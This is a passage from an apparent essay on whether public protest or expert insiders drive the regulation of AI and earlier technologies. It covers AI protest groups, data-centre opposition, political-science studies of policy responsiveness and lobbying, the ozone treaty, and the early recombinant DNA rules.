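One reader also pointed out that Harrison's original method assumed that each restriction was certain once the protests had happened, which exaggerated the protests' effect. Harrison corrected the definition. Another reader argued that AI companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that governments see AI as vital to economic competition. Harrison replied that the seed and fossil-fuel companies had also lobbied heavily, and that some of Reagan's advisers had opposed arms control on national security grounds.

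A third reader noted that governments had restricted most of these technologies only after people were already using them, which might be too late for a very powerful AI system. The cases may also understate what campaigns can do, because when a small campaign stops a technology early, people may later forget the campaign and assume the technology would have failed anyway.

### Pressure on companies

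A campaign can also pressure a company directly instead of the government. The political scientist Joseph Luders explains the success of civil rights protests partly by the losses they imposed on businesses and politicians. A shop owner facing a boycott compares the sales he is losing with what it would cost him to give in. By this reasoning, campaigners do best against a company that can meet their demands cheaply and depends on customers who can easily go elsewhere.

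In the 1980s, the environmental group Friends of the Earth urged shoppers to avoid aerosols containing CFCs, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. That made it easier for governments to tighten the international agreement on CFCs in 1990. But DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had meanwhile realised it could profit from selling substitutes, so the boycott was not the only reason the industry changed its position.

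AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell, and many of their customers are other businesses. But they depend on skilled employees, who are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. This pressure led Google to announce that it would not renew the contract and to publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons. No law required Google to keep that pledge, and it removed it in February 2025.

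### Groups that protest against AI

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It organises legal demonstrations and encourages members to contact their representatives. Its American branch welcomes anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI, and tries to appeal to both parties.

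PauseAI's protests have usually been small. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the group's American branch, has said people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In June 2025 a few dozen people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London offices, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about its new model. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. The company said it was keeping its commitments.

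StopAI, based in San Francisco, goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In 2025 other activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies. One of them, Michael Trazzi, told Transformer that a company feels pressure only if protesters come back every day and are "actually being annoying". The strikes brought news coverage, but no company agreed to stop development.

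ControlAI, a non-profit founded in London, also campaigns against superintelligence, but mainly by meeting with legislators. It also gives the public tools for writing to them, so it combines the public and elite-led routes. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support is a clearer result than most demonstrations have produced, though politicians can sign a statement without voting for a law or defending its drawbacks.

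Protest groups have had little money. In 2023 one full-time campaigner reported being funded by a single grant programme and small donors, and knowing of no other money for public advocacy from the usual AI safety donors. A commenter on Harrison's work complained that those donors spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research but would not give even tens of thousands to protests. The industry's political network, by contrast, began with more than $100 million.

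People also disagree about whether a mass movement would help. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, argued that simplistic slogans would dominate such a movement and that it would end up promoting unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that technical experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. She thinks the climate movement benefited from having many kinds of group with one overall goal. Striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction do not yet share an overall goal.

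### Local opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have more power than most AI protesters because developers often need permission from a council or planning board. The residents can attend a hearing, threaten to vote out the members or sue over a permit. They do not need national support, or even a shared view of AI.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted 142 local groups in 24 American states. It estimated that between May 2024 and March 2025 local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. These figures are the total value of the projects, not their owners' losses. A delayed project may still open, and some would have run into trouble over money or electricity even without protests.

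In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre called Project Blue into the city, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. Their opposition did not stop the project, but it led the developer to pursue it outside the city limits with a cooling system that would use much less water.

Blocking a data centre in one town has little effect on AI development if another town accepts it. Local opposition would matter more if so many places refused that companies could not get enough electricity or land, or if national politicians came to see data centres as an electoral risk.

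The two movements also want different things. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance could be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem. His example was the dispute over data centres' water use.

### Radical flanks, threats and violence

Most large movements include a *radical flank*, which is what political scientists call the people who use more extreme tactics than the rest. A radical flank can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making the moderates' demands look reasonable by comparison. It can also discredit everyone who shares its cause.

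Experiments have found both effects. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed participants descriptions of protests and found that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic, reduced support for the movement that used them. In later experiments, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that when one group used radical tactics, support for a more moderate group in the same movement increased. So people can dislike the radicals and still become more supportive of their cause. But the participants only read about the protests, and they gave their answers immediately afterwards.

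Insulate Britain's protests fit this pattern. In 2021 the group blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. Most people disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. According to Social Change Lab research described in Transformer, the protests still made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Social Change Lab studies protest to help movements, so an independent check would be useful.

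Violent protest is much riskier than peaceful protest. Wasow found that it moved white voters away from the party that supported civil rights, and Gethin and Pons found that protests generally caused a backlash only if they became violent. However, some studies of the 1960s find that governments spent more on welfare after riots. Officials may have been trying to prevent further unrest, even as many voters turned towards candidates who promised law and order.

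AI activists faced this problem in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by someone linked to StopAI. StopAI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI already barred its members from illegal activity, but a journalist or legislator may not distinguish between two groups with similar names and demands. A threat also gives companies a reason to increase security and avoid meeting protesters, including those who only want to deliver a letter.

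## When lawmakers follow public opinion

A campaign can win over most voters and still lose in the legislature. Politicians who want to keep their seats care how many people would change their vote over an issue, and the majority may include fewer of these people than the minority does.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favour a new rule on AI and 300 oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents would switch their vote over the rule, the district's representative loses 7 votes by refusing it and 15 by agreeing to it. She refuses, although 70% of her voters want the rule. If 5% of supporters would switch, she loses 35 votes by refusing and still loses 15 by agreeing, so she agrees.

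In this example, the rule became more important to its supporters, but nobody changed their mind about it. Only a small shift was needed, because the two losses are equal when just over 2% of supporters (15 out of 700) would switch. A poll in which almost everyone ranks AI below the economy therefore does not prove that politicians can ignore AI, especially in a close race.

In real elections, voters choose between candidates rather than policies, so a supporter of the rule may still vote for a representative who opposes it because he likes her opponent even less. If a representative supports the rule, an industry that opposes it can pay for advertisements against her on unrelated subjects, and she can lose votes among people who have never thought about the rule.

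### How often policy matches opinion

Political scientists use *policy responsiveness* to mean how much policy moves when public opinion moves. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 substantial changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked what happened to policy afterwards. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest for large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues. But policy often did not change, and with those cases included, it followed opinion less than half the time.

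Policy can also respond to public opinion without matching what the majority wants. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate each American state's support for 39 policies on subjects such as abortion, law enforcement and health care. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, even after they allowed for other influences, but it matched what the majority wanted only half the time.

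A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Four states each adopt a policy only if at least 65% of their people support it, and support is 45%, 55%, 60% and 70%. Policy responds to opinion, because only the fourth state, where support is highest, adopts the policy. But policy matches the majority in two of the four states, because the second and third states don't adopt it even though most of their people support it.

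According to *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, Lax and Phillips' work implies that policy is more likely to match public opinion on more salient issues, meaning those that matter more to people. Using newer data, the article confirms the mismatch between policy and opinion but finds some improvement on seven salient health and immigration policies. It also finds that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. Salience may not have caused all of this, since an issue can also become more salient because a government is about to act on it.

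Survey answers may differ from how people would vote on an actual law. Matsusaka (2024) avoided this problem by studying states where citizens can force a public vote on a new law by collecting enough signatures. The results of these votes showed what the majority in each legislator's district wanted. Legislators had sided with that majority in 66% of the 4,094 votes they cast on 32 such laws in nine states, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They may side with the majority more often on ordinary laws, because citizens rarely challenge a law that nearly everyone likes. In an earlier study of 10 high-profile issues, Matsusaka found that states had chosen the majority's option 59% of the time.

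Americans' own estimates are lower. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that people surveyed in competitive states and congressional districts estimated, on average, that federal politicians make the same decision as the majority only 35% of the time. That figure reflects people's impressions of Washington and doesn't measure how often politicians actually side with the majority.

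Even a close match would not prove that the public had led, because voters take some of their positions from politicians they trust.

### Do the rich get their way?

When policy departs from what the majority wants, it may be following the preferences of another group. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among the affluent, represented by people at the 90th percentile (a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars). They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

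Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support on its own predicted whether the government would adopt a proposal, but it predicted almost nothing once they accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. The table shows the estimated chance of adoption as one group's support rises from low to high while the other two stay neutral.

| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption with low support | Chance of adoption with high support |
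|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people or organised groups want them too. If so, the two-thirds match between opinion and policy that Page and Shapiro had found three decades earlier was largely a coincidence.

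Affluent and middle-income people often want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the two groups' levels of support differed by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Because the disagreements were few and small on average, a statistical model has little evidence about which group politicians follow.

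On the 185 disputed proposals, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a gap that chance could easily explain. This count probably makes the two groups look more equal than they were. The government did not adopt 125 of the proposals, and each time the group that opposed the change counts as the winner, even if the proposal would have failed anyway. The adoption rates are more informative, and by that measure the rich had an advantage but did not dominate. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

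Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even when the middle class and the affluent differ in how much they support a policy, the result is about what one would expect if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. This means the middle class loses less than the table suggests, though it does not prove that politicians follow the middle class.

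These replies concern income, but organised groups are a greater obstacle to a campaign to regulate an industry. In Gilens and Page's data, when interest groups took sides, most opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part on each issue. Individually, a business group had about as much influence as a mass-membership group. These estimates may be too high if groups tend to back proposals they already expect to pass.

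Campaigners for a new rule also have to overcome the American system's bias towards leaving things as they are. Proposals with narrow majority support passed only about 30% of the time, and even those favoured by 80% of the public passed only about 43%.

### The thermostat model

Policy also affects opinion. Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. The model has a simple formula:

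*relative preference = preferred policy − actual policy*

The relative preference is how much more of a policy people want than they already have. It is negative if they have more than they want. Suppose voters want the strictness of AI rules to be 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it is currently 2. Their relative preference is 5, and they tell pollsters that the government should do more. If a new law raises the strictness to 6, the relative preference falls to 1. Demand for more regulation has almost disappeared, although voters still want a strictness of 7.

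Wlezien tested this on government spending in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) and found that Americans' support for more spending tended to fall after spending rose. Defence is the clearest case. In 1980 most Americans told pollsters that the country was spending too little on it. By 1985, after President Reagan's military build-up, far more said it was spending too much than too little.

The model fits regulation less well. Journalists can report the size of a budget, but few voters know how strict the rules on AI are, so they probably react to what they think the government has done. The technology executives' voluntary accord with Trump could therefore reduce demand for a law if voters believe the accord has dealt with the problem. A strict rule that few voters have heard of might leave demand unchanged.

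Voters may also come to want stricter rules as the technology advances. In the example, if new dangers raise the preferred level from 7 to 9 after the law has passed, the relative preference rises back from 1 to 3. Pollsters who ask whether there is "too little" regulation measure only the difference between the preferred and actual levels. Steady poll results can mean that nothing has changed, or that the rules and the public's expectations have risen together.

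The model predicts that winning a law will reduce the public demand that helped a campaign pass it. This drop does not mean that voters regret the law, although its opponents may claim it does.

### What legislators know and whom they follow

Legislators need to know their constituents' opinions to follow them deliberately. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether this information changes votes. They surveyed people across New Mexico about a tax rebate the governor had proposed in 2008, then sent randomly chosen state legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

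The random choice makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of opinion with policy. The result also suggests that some mismatches between the two come from ignorance rather than from pressure by the rich or by lobbyists. But the study covered only one vote in one state, on a subject that did not threaten any particular industry.

Legislators also have to be willing to look at evidence of public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to use an online guide to their constituents' views. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about what their constituents thought. A campaign that commissions a district poll therefore cannot assume that publishing it will correct legislators' misperceptions.

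*Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, compared Twitter posts by members of Congress with posts by the public during 2013 and 2014. The researchers sorted the posts into topics and tested whether a rise in one group's attention to a topic predicted a later rise in the other's. Members of Congress were more likely to follow public discussion of a topic than to lead it, even after the researchers allowed for news coverage. They responded more to their own party's supporters than to the public as a whole.

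This fits Schiff's finding on AI's economic effects, and like that study, it shows the order of events better than the cause. A post on Twitter also commits a politician to much less than a vote does. The influence of supporters could be a problem for AI. If people in both parties worry about it but neither party's supporters talk about it much, members of Congress will have little reason to take it up.

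### What this predicts for AI

Most people in the countries pollsters have studied already want AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries and did not vary with political ideology.

The researchers then showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. Because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time, this implies that respondents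 chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed.

Respondents also leaned towards government control and international rules, though only about a quarter as strongly. Brazilians, however, slightly preferred to let technology firms write the rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance. Americans wanted safety and government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

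Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the European Union's approach is closest to what people want and that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and the market, is furthest from it, even for Americans. The mismatch may bother voters less than this suggests, because people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. Someone who prefers rules about safety might still accept rules that favour innovation.

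*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead in AI, which counts against the common objection that voters would change their minds about regulation if they considered competition with China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, however, most voters had also told the firm that they supported keeping America's lead. Politicians can therefore claim public support for either stricter rules or keeping the lead, as long as they do not mention the trade-off between them.

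The affluent are unlikely to be the main obstacle. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, but they preferred government control to company control more strongly. On AI, as on most issues, rich and middle-income people seem to want much the same things, so it may matter little which group politicians follow.

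Specific proposals are popular too. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found in a national survey that 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Gilens and Page's data suggest that a proposal this popular has a roughly 43% chance of adoption within four years. That estimate is probably too high for an AI agency, because the industry's political network is well funded and the Program chose its questions partly because earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties.

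The programme also found that majorities of both parties favoured the agency in all 28 competitive congressional districts it surveyed. A few hundred voters can decide these districts, so if AI does start to change votes, their representatives will have the most reason to respond. The survey does not show how many supporters would change their vote over the issue. Until more voters would, judging by the evidence on salience, Congress will tend to leave popular proposals alone and act first on the parts of the subject voters already talk about, such as jobs and electricity bills.

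Governments can also ask people directly, by inviting written comments on a policy. These consultations have reached very few people. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied one consultation each in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses. The American figure is about one response per million people. None of the three governments publicised its request widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not set up a way to respond to the comments.

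The respondents were also unrepresentative. In Colombia, 57.5% of responses came from universities and only one came from a person with no institutional category. Firms sent about 24% of the published Australian responses. Individuals sent 74% of the American ones, but these concerned a technical question that most voters have never considered: whether developers should release the inner workings of their AI models for anyone to use. The anonymous contributors strongly favoured openness.

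Aaronson and Moreno argue that policymakers are not really listening, and their evidence that officials failed to reply justifies complaint. It does not show that officials should have done what the comments asked, because 326 volunteers are a poor guide to what a country wants. Aaronson and Moreno recommend regular online town halls, wider publicity and more effort to reach groups that seldom take part. These changes would bring in more people, but legislators would still need a reason to care what the majority thinks and a representative survey to find out.

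## How insiders change policy without public pressure

Most rules that governments adopt never become an election issue. Their supporters need only the agreement of the few people who understand the subject and the few who have authority over it.

Suppose some biologists worry that a terrorist could order the DNA of a dangerous virus by post. They first have to convince other specialists, because an official who hears opposite advice from two professors will probably wait. They then draft a rule that companies could follow, such as a requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Next they look for an official who has both the power and a reason to put the rule into a regulation, a funding condition or a larger bill. Few people object when the official adopts it, because the issue is getting little public attention.

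The elite-led route can also fail at any step. The specialists may disagree, the draft may be impractical, or the official may change jobs. If the rule would cost an industry money, the industry will send its own specialists to argue against it.

### Networks of experts

Political scientists use the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts whom governments consult. In the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) describes its members as recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

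Haas attributes experts' influence to officials' uncertainty. A minister who does not understand the upper atmosphere cannot work out what her country should seek from a treaty about it. Experts interpret the evidence for her and so help define the national interest. If some of them take jobs in ministries and international bodies, their influence can continue after she leaves office.

By this definition, AI researchers are not a single epistemic community, because they disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control. The biologists who warned against mirror life come closer to being one, since they agreed on the danger and the remedy.

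Haas draws on a study of economic planning after the Second World War to argue that experts could agree only on subjects outside the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looks narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single-case studies can over-represent successes, as research on protest does.

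### Quiet politics

Organised business can also shape policy when the public is paying little attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, which matter greatly to managers but which few voters follow. He calls bargaining over such subjects *quiet politics*. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

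Corporate managers win policy contests that draw little public attention mainly because they know more than legislators, who tend to defer to them. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) considers this expertise and deference more important than campaign donations. When a government refers a question to an expert committee, firms often appoint some of its members, so the committee leans towards business from the start.

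According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the United States Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, took a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Voters often notice the issues that unite all of business.

Like businesses, powerful Danish unions use quiet politics, according to research reviewed in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021). A small group of worried scientists can try the same, but a company that opposes them will usually have more staff, better data and longer relationships with officials.

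### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Insiders fail much more often than accounts of powerful lobbies suggest. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which people lobbied the American federal government between 1999 and 2002. The researchers chose the issues by asking lobbyists which one they had worked on most recently (review in APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010), so the sample included obscure and hopeless efforts that a study of famous battles would have missed.

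In the presentation *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, Baumgartner (2008) reports that policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues studied after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 policies that had changed by then, 27 had changed substantially.

One failed campaign sought to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. Telephone companies paid for the campaign, consumer groups joined it, and nobody organised against it. The House of Representatives passed a repeal bill in May 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, the president vetoed a spending bill that included the repeal, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone.

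Money did little to predict who won. The researchers added up the resources of everyone on each side of an issue, and the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

In Baumgartner's more detailed models, resources do have some effect. The table shows each side's estimated chance of success. "Fewer" and "more" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resource advantage over its opponents.

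| Goal | Fewer resources | More resources | President's administration actively opposed to the goal | Administration not actively opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing policy | 76% | 94% | 29% | 88% |
| Change existing policy | 17% | 32% | 6% | 24% |

After four years, greater resources no longer helped campaigns seeking change. The administration's position mattered more than money, so insiders have good reason to look for a sponsor in the administration before they look for donors. The evidence that powerful allies in general help is less certain. Baumgartner reported that the side with more allies in the White House and party leadership won 78% of the time, but that figure covers only 23 issues, and the team's earlier calculations had shown no such advantage.

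These results do not prove that wealth has little influence on policy. Baumgartner makes the point with a simple equation:

*policy = power + chance*

If policy in every year is the sum of power and chance, then a change in policy is the sum of the changes in each. Power shifts little in two or four years, so most policy changes in that time will look random, even if the powerful wrote the original policy. An industry that secured weak rules a decade ago needs only to keep them, and when it succeeds, policy doesn't change. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, a university magazine, that the political system is biased towards the wealthy.

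The study also seems to conflict with Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups' support predicts whether a proposal passes. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both findings can be right, because a few entrenched groups may influence what passes while the total spending on each side cancels out.

### Protecting the ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

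The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a favourite example of experts' influence, but American shoppers also had a large part in it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The extra ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer.

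The public reacted before the government did. In November 1974 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned for an immediate ban on spray cans containing CFCs, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). Shoppers began to avoid the cans. On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines, according to its *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. Other large companies followed.

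Time's *Ozone Alert* describes a more cautious National Research Council report, which expected the government to curb at least some sprays eventually but advised it to wait for up to two years while research continued. Federal agencies did not order the phase-out until March 1978. By then, fluorocarbon emissions from aerosols had fallen 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Some of that drop came from manufacturers changing the propellant, so it does not mean that shoppers gave up 41% of their sprays.

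The order of events therefore suggests that public pressure led to the American ban, although officials were also acting. In 1975 a federal task force had already recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Officials also encouraged the boycott. The CPSC, the American consumer safety regulator, said warning labels on sprays were meant to encourage consumers to cut back voluntarily while the ban took effect.

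A comparison with Europe supports the same conclusion. European governments had access to the same research, but most rejected an American-style ban, and their manufacturers kept selling CFCs for sprays. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) say consumer pressure reduced American demand before federal agencies acted. The comparison is rough because European governments also had chemical companies to protect, and Sweden did restrict aerosols.

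After the ban, Americans lost interest. Plans to regulate other uses of CFCs stalled as scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and the Reagan administration showed little enthusiasm for regulation. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth points out that leading newspapers in four countries published very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when officials developed much of the framework for a treaty. It concludes that governments acted without public pressure. That is fair for those eight years, but it leaves out the boycott before them and the alarm that followed.

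In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They could not yet prove that CFCs had caused it, but a hole was much easier to picture than a gradual decline, and journalists and the public became interested again. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials influenced when governments acted on CFCs and how strict the rules were. They collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the scientists Molina and Rowland alongside Richard Benedick, a senior State Department official. Counting officials as members makes the theory harder to test, because a network that includes policymakers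 will nearly always seem to have influenced their policy.

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits on them in 1986. In June two of its scientists began a review, which concluded that growing production would significantly deplete the ozone layer. In September a trade association that DuPont had helped to organise publicly supported international limits, and the company then did so too. DuPont also had a commercial reason to support them, because CFCs had become barely profitable and substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing.

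The boycott had helped create that commercial reason. When Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, producers were left with too much factory capacity and could not raise prices for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe's account suggests that this made it easier for DuPont to favour a treaty in 1986, though that was not the aim of shoppers in 1975.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The treaty was better designed than the American ban that shoppers had forced. That ban covered spray cans, which people could see and refuse to buy, but by the mid-1980s growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction. The treaty covered all these uses because it limited production.

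### Insiders in AI and biosecurity

People who want governments to prevent AI or biological disasters have set up several ways to reach officials directly. One is fellowships that pay specialists to work in a legislator's office or a government agency, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a programme since 1973, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service does the same for AI and biosecurity. The office gets an employee who understands the technology, at little or no cost. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks, was paying for Horizon's fellows, and that critics feared this would draw lawmakers' attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

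Think tanks can spend two years drafting a proposal that no official has requested, so that it is ready when Kingdon's policy window opens. They also employ people between government jobs. Jason Matheny, for example, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019, joined the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND, a large research organisation, in 2022.

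Technical standards settle details that legislators leave open. The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and European standards bodies write the specifications. Once the Union has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In biosecurity, leading sellers of synthetic DNA have shared a procedure for screening orders and customers since 2009. Engineers and biologists can write better tests than most legislators, but many of them work for companies, which is the situation Culpepper warns about.

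Advocates can brief legislators privately without preparing a technical draft. Leticia García of ControlAI described meeting more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. She found that very few were well informed about AI's risks. After many of ControlAI's meetings, parliamentarians gave their public support, though those who agree to a briefing may already be more sympathetic than their colleagues.

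The evidence on fellowships has the same problem. An office that asks for an AI fellow is probably interested in AI already, so the laws it later proposes do not show what the fellow contributed. A foundation could find out by assigning fellows to interested offices at random, as Butler and Nickerson did when they randomly chose which New Mexico legislators received polling results.

Insiders can also influence company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that specified which model capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. These policies did not require legislation, and the people who wrote the capability tests understood the models.

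In a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. It would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore no longer covers a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners and outsiders have most reason to want such a pledge. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

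The original policy may still have led Anthropic to build safeguards earlier than it otherwise would have. But the company could change it without anyone else's consent, as Google had done with its pledge on AI weapons. Outsiders can measure a company against its voluntary policy, but after February 2026 they could hardly treat such a promise as a substitute for law.

### Speed, secrecy and legitimacy

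Insiders can act quickly when an official already has the necessary authority, as the NIH did the day after Asilomar. They can also keep a plan secret when publicity would defeat it. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some of the rules took effect the day officials released them, and the government asked for public comments only afterwards. A long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile.

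A policy that needed only one official's signature may be as easy to cancel as it was to adopt. President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Insider agreements can last if the companies involved continue to benefit from them. In Ireland, according to research that Culpepper reviews, successive governments kept favourable tax policies for American technology firms through years of financial crisis and austerity, even when the party in power changed. The firms relied on the government to defend their interests in the European Union, and the government relied on their investment.

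Secrecy and deference to experts also make a policy easier to attack once people notice it. Swiss business associations, long used to settling matters privately with officials, lost national votes on executive pay and immigration even though their members were largely united. They defeated a proposed inheritance tax, but to do so they had to argue their case in public and persuade voters that the tax would ruin small family firms.

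## Biotechnology since 1974 and whether the public or the experts moved first

Molecular biologists wrote their first safety rules mostly in private, but within a year and a half some of them had to defend their work at a public hearing. Governments have since restricted genetically modified crops, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and mirror life. Historians know the dates of most of these decisions, and in some cases they can compare places that had the same technology but very different public attitudes.

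### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make *recombinant DNA* by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In June 1973 biologists at a meeting in New Hampshire realised how easy this was becoming and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his experiments because colleagues worried about it. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. They also asked the National Institutes of Health to appoint an advisory committee, which it did that October, and proposed the conference that was later held at Asilomar.

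No campaign had demanded any of this, and most newspaper readers probably first heard of gene splicing from coverage of the letter, so the experts moved first.

The scientists' reasons were more mixed. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned them that they might be liable if someone fell ill, and that outsiders would impose rules if scientists did not. The scientists agreed on their statement the next morning. Many feared the organisms, but they also feared losing control of their field. They were therefore partly influenced by the prospect of public anger, which had not yet arisen.

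Senator Edward Kennedy complained later in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. In June 1976 the NIH replaced the interim rules with full guidelines, which banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory, and P4 was the kind used for the deadliest viruses.

### The Cambridge hearings

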